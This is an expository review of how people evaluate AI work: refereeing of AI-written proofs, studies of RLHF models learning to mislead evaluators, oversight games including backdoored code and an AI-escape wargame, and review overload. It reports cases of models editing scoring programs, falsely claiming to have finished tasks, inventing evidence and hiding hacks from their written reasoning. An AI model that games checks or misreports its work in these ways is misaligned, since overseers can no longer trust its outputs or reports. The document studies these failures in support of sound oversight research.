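Mathematicians normally judge a proof from the finished text, since a proof should contain everything needed to check it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough review of this kind. Four AI systems each attempted ten research problems that the problems' contributors had solved but whose solutions were not yet published. A technical fault stopped one system from answering one problem, leaving 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each.

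The organisers had left the grading of their first batch to informal online discussion. For the second, they ran something closer to a journal's review:

1. **Advance statements.** Before the test, the contributors wrote down what was new in their own solution, how it worked and how hard the problem was. Another expert checked each human solution.
2. **Blinding.** According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the people who ran the tests knew the AI systems only as A, B, C and D. The referees received the solutions under random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger.
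3. **Refereeing.** Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. Two or three of them graded each solution, depending on how intricate it seemed. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, but had to reach their own verdicts.
4. **Grading.** The grades were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject". If a solution contained an error, the referee asked whether she would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction. If so, it needed only minor revisions.
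5. **Editing.** The editors combined the recommendations into one verdict and published it with the referees' reports.

The editors rated 5 solutions essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, and both ratings counted as passes. Another 3 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19.

Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' recommendations but no overall measure of agreement, such as kappa. In their written summaries, the editors report unanimous recommendations for 22 solutions and disagreements over two. For the other 15, they focus on the reasons. Neither disagreement affected whether the solution passed, since one was between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" and the other between "major revisions" and "reject". This suggests that the referees agreed well on whether solutions should pass. But they worked in the same place and could talk to one another,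 so their verdicts were not fully independent.

The referees often found that an AI solution covered routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest one. It might describe that step as "standard", or cite a paper that did not contain the result. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the hardest step, and a statement written in advance can help her find it. For problem 4, the contributor had explained which idea was new, so one referee could say that a solution contained some of the contributor's ideas but not the most novel one.

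Reviewers needed specialist knowledge to find some faults. One solution to problem 5 misquoted a theorem it relied on, claiming that a property holds everywhere when the theorem guarantees it only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble isolating this error. Specialists also recognised when unusual work was sound. Another solution to problem 5 took a different route from the human solution, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

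Reviewers could not answer every question from the finished text alone. Two solutions to problem 1 used ideas similar to those in published work by Dan Turetsky without citing it. A referee wrote that this would be a serious lapse if the AI system had known the work. Finding out whether it had would require reading the system's logs, which the organisers also published.

### One solution at a time or several together

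The TRACE study offers some support for side-by-side review. The best score AI models achieved at detecting hacks was 45% when they judged coding records one at a time and 63% when they saw records in groups. Most of the improvement in naming the type of hack came from increasing the group from one record to five, and increasing it to ten added little. The models also did better when a larger share of the group was harmless, perhaps because the harmless records showed them what ordinary work looked like.

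These results are for AI models, and Deshpande and colleagues did not test whether people benefit in the same way. The closest human evidence is the Flemish essay experiment, in which students who compared essays paid more attention to content and structure. First Proof's referees also saw several solutions to the same problem, which let them notice, for example, that two solutions to problem 1 made the same argument and omitted the same citations.

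Comparing solutions is less useful when they share a fault. Two of the solutions to problem 3 came from systems that used the same underlying OpenAI model. Both relied on the same two unproved claims and cited papers that did not contain them. A reviewer who compared only these two solutions could have mistaken their similarity for confirmation. Including a solution from a person or an unrelated system would be safer.

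### One grade or several

An overall verdict lets an expert react to a fault that nobody thought to list, but it can also hide the reason for a grade. In First Proof's second batch, correctness had the most weight, and referees could not grade a correct solution below "minor revisions" however bad its citations were. One solution to problem 2 followed a recent paper almost line by line in places without citing it. The editors said a journal would probably have rejected such a submission from a person immediately, but this solution received the same grade as solutions with small gaps in the mathematics.

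First Proof changed this for its third batch in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* explains that thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank answer or one openly presented as partial received zero. A system could therefore score higher with an openly partial solution than with a wrong one presented as complete. In the second batch, the editors graded two solutions to problem 5 "reject", although one openly identified its gap and the other was wrongly presented as a complete proof.

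Separate scores work best when reviewers also explain in writing where the fault is. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, turned First Proof's referee reports into a test set of 16 proofs with 24 errors located by experts. A sponsor could reuse her own reviewers' reports in the same way to train and test new evaluators.

### How many readers, and how much time

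Adding readers reduces one kind of error more than the other, depending on how the sponsor combines their verdicts. Suppose each reader misses 30% of faulty solutions and flags 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for rejecting a solution | False approval rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single reader flags it | 30% | 10% |
| At least one of three readers flags it | 2.7% | 27% |
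| At least two of three readers flag it | 22% | 2.8% |

The improvement will be smaller in practice if the readers tend to miss the same errors. For example, problem contributors suggested the First Proof referees, so some of the referees may have shared a background. Examining referees' reasons can also work better than counting their votes. A referee who points to a real error is right even if two others missed it. On the other hand, one referee found a step unclear in a solution to problem 2, but further analysis showed that the step followed from a textbook formula.

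Each First Proof referee had at most four solutions to read in two days, or about half a day for each. Reviewing this carefully takes a lot of expert time. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this kind of review gives more nuanced verdicts than pass or fail, but that the verdicts are subjective and experts must repeat the work for every new AI system.

Some solutions need less than half a day. One answer to problem 4 stated two false inequalities on its first page, and a referee could show this with a short calculation. The referees spent a long time on one solution to problem 8, trying to work out whether its main gap could be filled. A referee may be able to reject a solution in a few minutes, but can rarely accept a difficult one that quickly. A sponsor can begin with a quick reading to remove clear failures, as the DeepMind team did with Aletheia's answers, and send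 the rest to specialists. She should also send the specialists a few of the quick rejections, to check whether any were mistaken.

### Signs that deserve a closer look

The signs below come from cases in these studies. None of them proves that a solution is faulty. For example, Google's agent once edited the test script, but its program was correct and also passed the original script.

| Sign | Documented case |
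|---|---|
| The result is implausibly good | o3's code seemed to run almost infinitely fast because it copied an answer that the scoring program had already calculated (METR) |
| The agent changed how its work is scored | o3 replaced part of a scoring program so that every answer passed (METR) |
| A program passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones | Ten of 14 such programs were hacks or rules of thumb, and four were honest mistakes (Gabor and colleagues) |
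| A cited theorem is almost identical to what the solver had to prove | A solution to problem 4 credited such a theorem to an earlier paper, which does not contain it (Abouzaid and colleagues) |
| The hardest step gets the least explanation | A solution to problem 8 dealt with its crucial step in one vague paragraph (Abouzaid and colleagues) |
| The two sides of a formula grow at different rates | In a solution to problem 4, doubling every length multiplied one side by 16 and the other by 32 (Abouzaid and colleagues) |
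| The conclusion differs from the question | Another solution to problem 4 proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts (Abouzaid and colleagues) |
| A cited source is older than the idea it supposedly defines | A solution to problem 10 invented a definition and cited a paper from before the general concept existed (Abouzaid and colleagues) |

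## When a system is trained to win the evaluator's approval

The systems in the last section were not trained on the verdicts of the reviewers who caught them. When an evaluator's verdicts become the reward, training favours any change that leads her to approve more of the system's work, whether it removes a fault or only makes the fault harder to see.

Suppose an AI model produces 100 outputs. Sixty are sound, 30 have faults the evaluator can see, and 10 have faults she cannot see. Developers then train the model on her verdicts until she finds nothing to reject. Of the 30 outputs with visible faults, 15 become sound and 15 end up with faults she cannot see.

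| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs | 60 | 75 |
| Outputs with faults she can see | 30 | 0 |
| Outputs with faults she cannot see | 10 | 25 |
| Approval | 70% | 100% |
| False approval rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Share of approved outputs that are faulty | 10 of 70 (14%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

The model has improved by 15 percentage points, but approval has risen by 30. The evaluator is no worse than before, and she would give the same verdicts if she saw the original 100 outputs again. Her false approval rate has quadrupled because the only faults left are the ones she always missed.

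The false approval rate can also make helpful training look harmful. If training had repaired all 30 visible faults, 90 outputs would be sound, and she would still approve all 10 faulty ones. Her false approval rate would again be 100%, even though the training had only removed faults. To tell the two cases apart, a sponsor has to count the faulty outputs that get through (25 in the first case, 10 in the second) or compare the same tasks before and after training.

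Whether training produces sound answers or convincing wrong ones depends largely on whether the model can do the task. Both earn the same reward, so training moves towards whichever is easier to produce. If the task is beyond the model, it can only produce the wrong answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites two companies' reports on coding tasks that the models could not do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when the task was impossible, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts.

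### The robot hand and the reward model

In an early case of a hidden fault, a robot hand seemed to grasp a ball while hovering in front of it. Krakovna and colleagues trace the case to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper on training AI systems with human feedback. The evaluator missed the gap between hand and ball because she saw the scene through one camera, not because she lacked skill. Anybody looking from the side would have seen it. Hovering earned her approval, so the robot could learn to do it without any idea of deceiving her.

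Krakovna and colleagues note that developers can use additional feedback to correct such behaviour. But evaluators watching from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same trick, so the extra feedback has to come from someone who can see what the first evaluator could not.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far a system can push a flawed reward before the real quality of its work falls. Theirs was the experiment, described earlier, in which a "gold" reward model replaced the human raters and another model learned to imitate it. They fitted a curve for each of two ways to optimise. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence, so that x measures how far the system has moved from its starting point. The change in the gold score is then roughly

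x(α − βx) when the system writes many answers and submits the one that the imitation scores highest

x(α − β log x) when developers use reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how quickly the work improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at x = α/2β and returns to its starting value at x = α/β. The imitation's score keeps rising over the same range, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

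That experiment shows a system exploiting an imitation of its judge, which is less dangerous than exploiting the judge. Wen and colleagues point out that people can still reject bad work once they recognise it. They give the example of a model trained to raise an automatic score for summaries, which produced summaries so hard to read that anyone could see something was wrong. In their own study, they tested whether work that satisfies the imitation can also win people's approval.

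### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues used two tasks, on which the evaluators spent 150 hours. In the reading task, a model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one answer and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which were small even in 2024. The researchers first taught each model to imitate good examples, then trained it further with RLHF.

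The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task. One came from a reward model that imitated people's ratings of arguments on the same kind of question. The other came from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they studied how their evaluators worked. Because the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

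The evaluators had some relevant experience and had passed a trial. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept 10 after removing those who cheated or were careless. Readers had three minutes for each answer, while programmers had ten and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they never judged the same question twice.

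| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. On questions with two possible answers, evaluators who read the argument had an error rate of 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They could not rely on the passage instead, because its roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) take about a quarter of an hour to read at normal speed.

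Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out the harmless explanation that training repairs the visible faults and leaves the hidden ones. In the worked example, 25 outputs are faulty both times, and approval of those 25 rises from 40% to 100%. If training had repaired every visible fault, the same calculation would have given 100% both times. A rise therefore means that the model's wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing.

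The evaluators worked about as hard on both versions of the model. Readers used the full three minutes for each, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a gullible few: 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% of programmers. With only ten programmers, the last result just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

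Another comparison suggests that the reward was the cause. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on true correctness instead of one that imitated human ratings, and had people judge answers to a sample of 160 questions. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. On the reading task, their explanations were generally unconvincing, which left evaluators unsure.

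### How the faults became hidden

Evaluators' comments show which signs of error disappeared after RLHF. On the reading task, the model often invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before it the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, about free-to-read journals, the model after RLHF backed a wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of spending figures, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed at once, but after RLHF it defended the same answer throughout. Its errors about cause and effect also became subtler.

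On the programming task, evaluators often first looked for code that would crash on unusual input, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. After RLHF, the model wrote fewer such lines. Its faulty programs also had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to follow and relied more on running tests. But they usually wrote simple tests, and training had rewarded programs that pass simple tests.

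In one example, the programs from before and after RLHF were both wrong. The earlier one passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but it was clearly laid out, and the evaluator could find its mistake. The later one passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote and so won approval.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity, but it did no better. It was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but hardly better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. Success at catching planted deception may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can catch faults that arise through training.

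### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reran part of the study and found serious problems with the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, and an AI model they used as a check rated about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable as a result. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not distinguish true arguments from false ones.

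These conditions are close to the worst in the worked example. A model that cannot find the right answer cannot fix visible faults by making the work sound, and a reward model that cannot check the answer can only reward arguments that seem convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1), and a prompt to reason first. They also gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

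They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but the text was missing again in this last run and they saw no reward hacking, which they defined as a rising reward with falling accuracy. Accuracy did not fall. The newer model or the new prompt must therefore have mattered too, but they did not test those separately.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check it. Chandna and colleagues answer that the published paper never mentioned these choices, and that a company would treat them as bugs. This objection is strong because Wen and colleagues had presented their result as arising from standard practice.

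The critique does not undermine all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training with the task-specific reward, which produced the 58.5% error rate, or any of the work with human evaluators. On the programming task, they found that the code truncated about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on that task. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

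The corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong. Nobody has tested how many of those errors people would catch, which is the figure a sponsor would most want. The human results are still good evidence that a model can lose the cues people use without becoming more accurate, but weak evidence about how often this happens when developers give the model what it needs to answer correctly.

The choice of evaluators also limits what can be concluded about experts. They were competent readers and students, not specialists, and they worked under short deadlines, while a First Proof referee had about half a day for each solution. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' ability, and asked them only for a verdict and a level of confidence. No experiment described here shows whether this kind of training would produce a model that misleads specialists who have enough time. On the other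 hand, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is weak by the standards of late 2026.

### Judges weaker than the system they judge

Evidence on wider gaps in ability comes from experiments in which AI models play both sides. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models compete in four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

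1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind in the game would therefore win about one time in eleven. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, and Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating that rating to the model's skill on each side of each game.

They used those lines to estimate how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every link must hold. The table gives the estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of links for each game.

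| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify a secret opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random would be right half the time. Debate looks far safer than the other games because a random player almost never wins those. The success rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

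Backdoor Code, from Engels and colleagues, is the closest to a review for gamed metrics, because the faulty program must pass the original tests. More capable models did better at planting faults, but only because more of their faults worked. Their working faults were no more likely to escape the overseer. This differs from what Wen and colleagues found, perhaps because Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive but did not train them on the overseers' verdicts. Greater capability and training for approval are separate problems, and a sponsor may face both.

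In the other three games, greater general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent. But a panel of people stays at about the same level while developers release more capable models. Other models can help the panel. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that an AI critic cut model judges' false approvals by 7 to 10 points in three of five pairings.

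No people played these games, so the percentages are not forecasts for human evaluators. The researchers calculated them from fitted lines and never ran a whole chain. The scale of ability is also uncertain because it comes from users' votes on chatbot answers, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly measure what people like.

### A penalty that removes the evidence

Reading the trajectory can expose faults that are invisible in the finished work, and METR's reviewers easily confirmed some hacks because the model had openly described its strategy. Training can remove that evidence too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

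According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, there were about four times as many unmentioned hacks at the end as at the start.

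A similar run is evidence that the penalty was the cause. In that run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The run with the penalty was small, and Google did not use it for any product, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

Google measured the model's behaviour and did not test human reviewers, but it is fairly safe to infer that a reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would have caught fewer hacks by the end. Worse, she might have concluded from the drop in confessions that the model was cheating less. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same principle applies to any evidence that reviewers depend on, such as a programmer's notes or an accountant's working papers. If people lose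 pay for what they admit in their notes, they may leave it out and keep doing it.

### Where people are already behind

Whether evaluators are outmatched today depends on the kind of work. The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

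Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they started further behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

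So the gap between system and evaluator has appeared first where a computer can check the answer. An evaluator who could not have written a program herself can still run it against a good set of tests. Where a review depends on her judgement, she often still knows more than the system does. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test-design task cannot show how well METR's staff would avoid approving designs that look useful but are not. Their opinion was the measure of success, so any design they wrongly approved would have counted as a good one. There is also no sign that developers had trained the models to win those reviewers' approval.

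### Tasks on which experts disagree

Some tasks have no dependable check. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People struggle to define what a bus looks like, but they easily recognise one in a photograph. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which people repeatedly make the same mistakes, such as deciding what a body of research implies. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence.

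Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. The goal is a safe system, but researchers can't release a possibly dangerous one to find out whether it is safe, so they measure substitutes such as its honesty in tests. Someone then has to judge how well those measurements reflect the goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

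They expect AI errors to be harder for reviewers to catch than human ones. This is partly because, as in the worked example, training on approval makes the remaining errors more likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test of whether a model is scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. Some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. The volume of AI work will also put reviewers under pressure to hurry.

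Errors that share a cause are a further problem. Suppose ten papers each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If their errors all come from the same assumption, the chance is one in five. A reviewer could check every paper carefully, find each one reasonable, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

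Bowkis and colleagues accept the objection that human researchers also write to please referees and that science has progressed anyway. But they argue that science corrects itself when later experiments expose mistakes, whereas a mistaken safety assessment might do its damage before anyone could correct it. This argument is weaker for most sponsors, because a bad program or a wrong proof can be withdrawn. The paper makes its case by argument, without an experiment, and cites no measurement of how much more often reviewers miss AI errors than human ones. The paper's claim that training for approval can lead to hidden errors has some support from a study with people by Wen and colleagues, but that study used much simpler tasks and had the flaws described above.

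### Noticing that the evaluators are outmatched

A sponsor who sees only the approval rate cannot tell real improvement from better concealment. In the worked example, she would see approval rise from 70% to 100% and might take that as success. She needs a second assessment that the system has never been trained to satisfy. She could, for example, give a random sample of approved outputs to reviewers with more time, more information or a different method, and keep their verdicts out of the training.

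The sample has to be fairly large. In the example, the share of approved outputs that are faulty rises from 14% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the sponsor would need thorough checks on about 210 approved outputs from before the training and 210 from after it. With only 20 from each period, she will probably find faults both times but will not know whether the share of faulty outputs has risen.

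She can also repeat the evaluators' test with outputs from the newest version of the system, using tasks that both the old and new versions get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. A score from an older version measures how well evaluators detected that version's faults, which may differ from the new version's.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study the problem indirectly when no better reviewer is available. Researchers can give non-experts a task that specialists find easy to check, and see how often the non-experts accept a wrong answer. Or they can use finished research projects whose results came out after the AI model's training data ended, so the answers were not in that data. Both methods can measure how people perform when they have less expertise than the system, but neither can reveal a fault that today's specialists would also miss. The quick and thorough verdicts would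 then agree, and the sponsor would see nothing wrong.

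## Too much to check, rare faults and fading skill

Evaluators can also miss faults they are able to recognise. AI agents may produce more work than evaluators have time to read, faults may be so rare that evaluators stop expecting them, and evaluators' skill may fade as AI takes over the work they used to do.

### More output than reviewers can read

Suppose a team of ten developers can spare 80 hours a week for review, and carefully reviewing one code change takes an hour. Before the team used AI agents, it made 50 changes a week and could review them all. Suppose also that 5% of changes are faulty, that a careful review catches 70% of those, and that the team accepts the remaining changes unread when it runs out of time.

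The middle column of the table uses a real figure for the growth in output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that regular contributors to open-source AI projects submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024.

| | Before agents | Output up 183% | Ten times the output |
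|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 50 | 142 | 500 |
| Share the team can review carefully | 100% | 56% | 16% |
| Time for each change if the team reads them all | 60 minutes | 34 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Faulty changes accepted per week | 0.75 | 4.3 | 22 |

In the middle column, the team produces 2.8 times as much but accepts almost six times as many faulty changes, although its reviewers' skill has not changed.

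The team could spend the time that agents save on more review. If all ten developers spent a 40-hour week on review, they could read 400 changes, which is enough for the middle column but not the last. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, accept that automation could free people for oversight. But they distinguish an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because the organisation may decide that using that capacity costs too much.

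Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Their evidence comes from 224 organisations that share code on GitHub, where developers review each other's proposed changes. About 80% of accepted proposals with no sign of AI use were reviewed by someone other than the author, much the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on proposals with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others.

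If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and each line gets 36–46% as many comments, the total number of comments has stayed about the same or risen slightly. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different groups of contributors, but the result is what one would expect if people had a fixed amount of time for review. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to add. The study did not measure whether more faults got through.

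*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. Agents keep asking users to approve the next step, and users gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. People who rarely do the work themselves also become less able to step in when something goes wrong, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

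This position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is developers' own accounts, and some comes from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. In one cited study that is directly relevant to gamed metrics, experienced developers who supervised coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewers who do this are relying on the metric they were supposed to check.

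Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail.

### How a comprehension audit would work

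Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. The audit resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis:

1. Independent auditors with expert knowledge learn how the organisation works. They then choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the way a model is trained. They pick some pieces at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review.
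2. The auditors study the code, results and records before they tell the developers about the audit.
3. The developers get too little notice to cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect.
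4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the organisation may not release anything that depends on the work until the developers have filled the gap in their knowledge. They can appeal, and the result does not affect anyone's performance review.

Developers would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what is generally understood in the industry.

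The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a share f of the work would fail and the auditors choose at random, the chance that n audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but with a rate of 5% they need 90. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours of staff time.

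Nobody has run such a trial. If one found no gaps, either the developers understood their work or the auditors failed to notice that they didn't, and the result would not show which. A pass would also not show that the work serves its goal, because the grading rules do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding. The audit checks whether developers know what their work does, which they must know before they can judge whether it meets the goal.

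### Why people miss what they seldom see

Someone with plenty of time can still miss a fault because faults are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the classic demonstration, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in artificial baggage images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

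Experts, too, miss more faults when faults are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

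People are also more likely to miss a particular type of target when that type is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Searchers | How often targets appeared | Share of targets missed |
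|---|---|---|
| People searching artificial baggage (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | 50% | 7% |
| | 1% | 30% |
| Breast radiologists (Evans and colleagues) | 50% | 12% |
| | About 1% | 30% |
| Game players (Association for Psychological Science) | More than 1% | 8% |
| | Less than 0.15% | 73% |

The radiologists knew that the second session was a study, so rarity may not explain all of the difference. But Evans and colleagues point out that one would expect doctors to try harder with apparently real patients, and the radiologists missed cancers more often in those patients.

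People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not consistently change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects.

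A higher threshold for reporting a fault makes sense when faults are rare, unless missing one would have very serious consequences, but people seem to raise their threshold whatever the consequences. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses to wandering attention.

### Whether feedback and planted faults help

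Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find, so they probably stop expecting targets. Telling reviewers each time they correctly approve work could have the same effect.

Planting extra targets works better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images with frequent targets and feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

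*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested scattering the planted targets through the work instead. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, one in ten of which contained a T. For 50 of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the ordinary ones, all with a T. The other 52 students had a single burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. After each extra display, the researchers showed the student where the T was or said there was none. Both arrangements helped students find more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed very rare.

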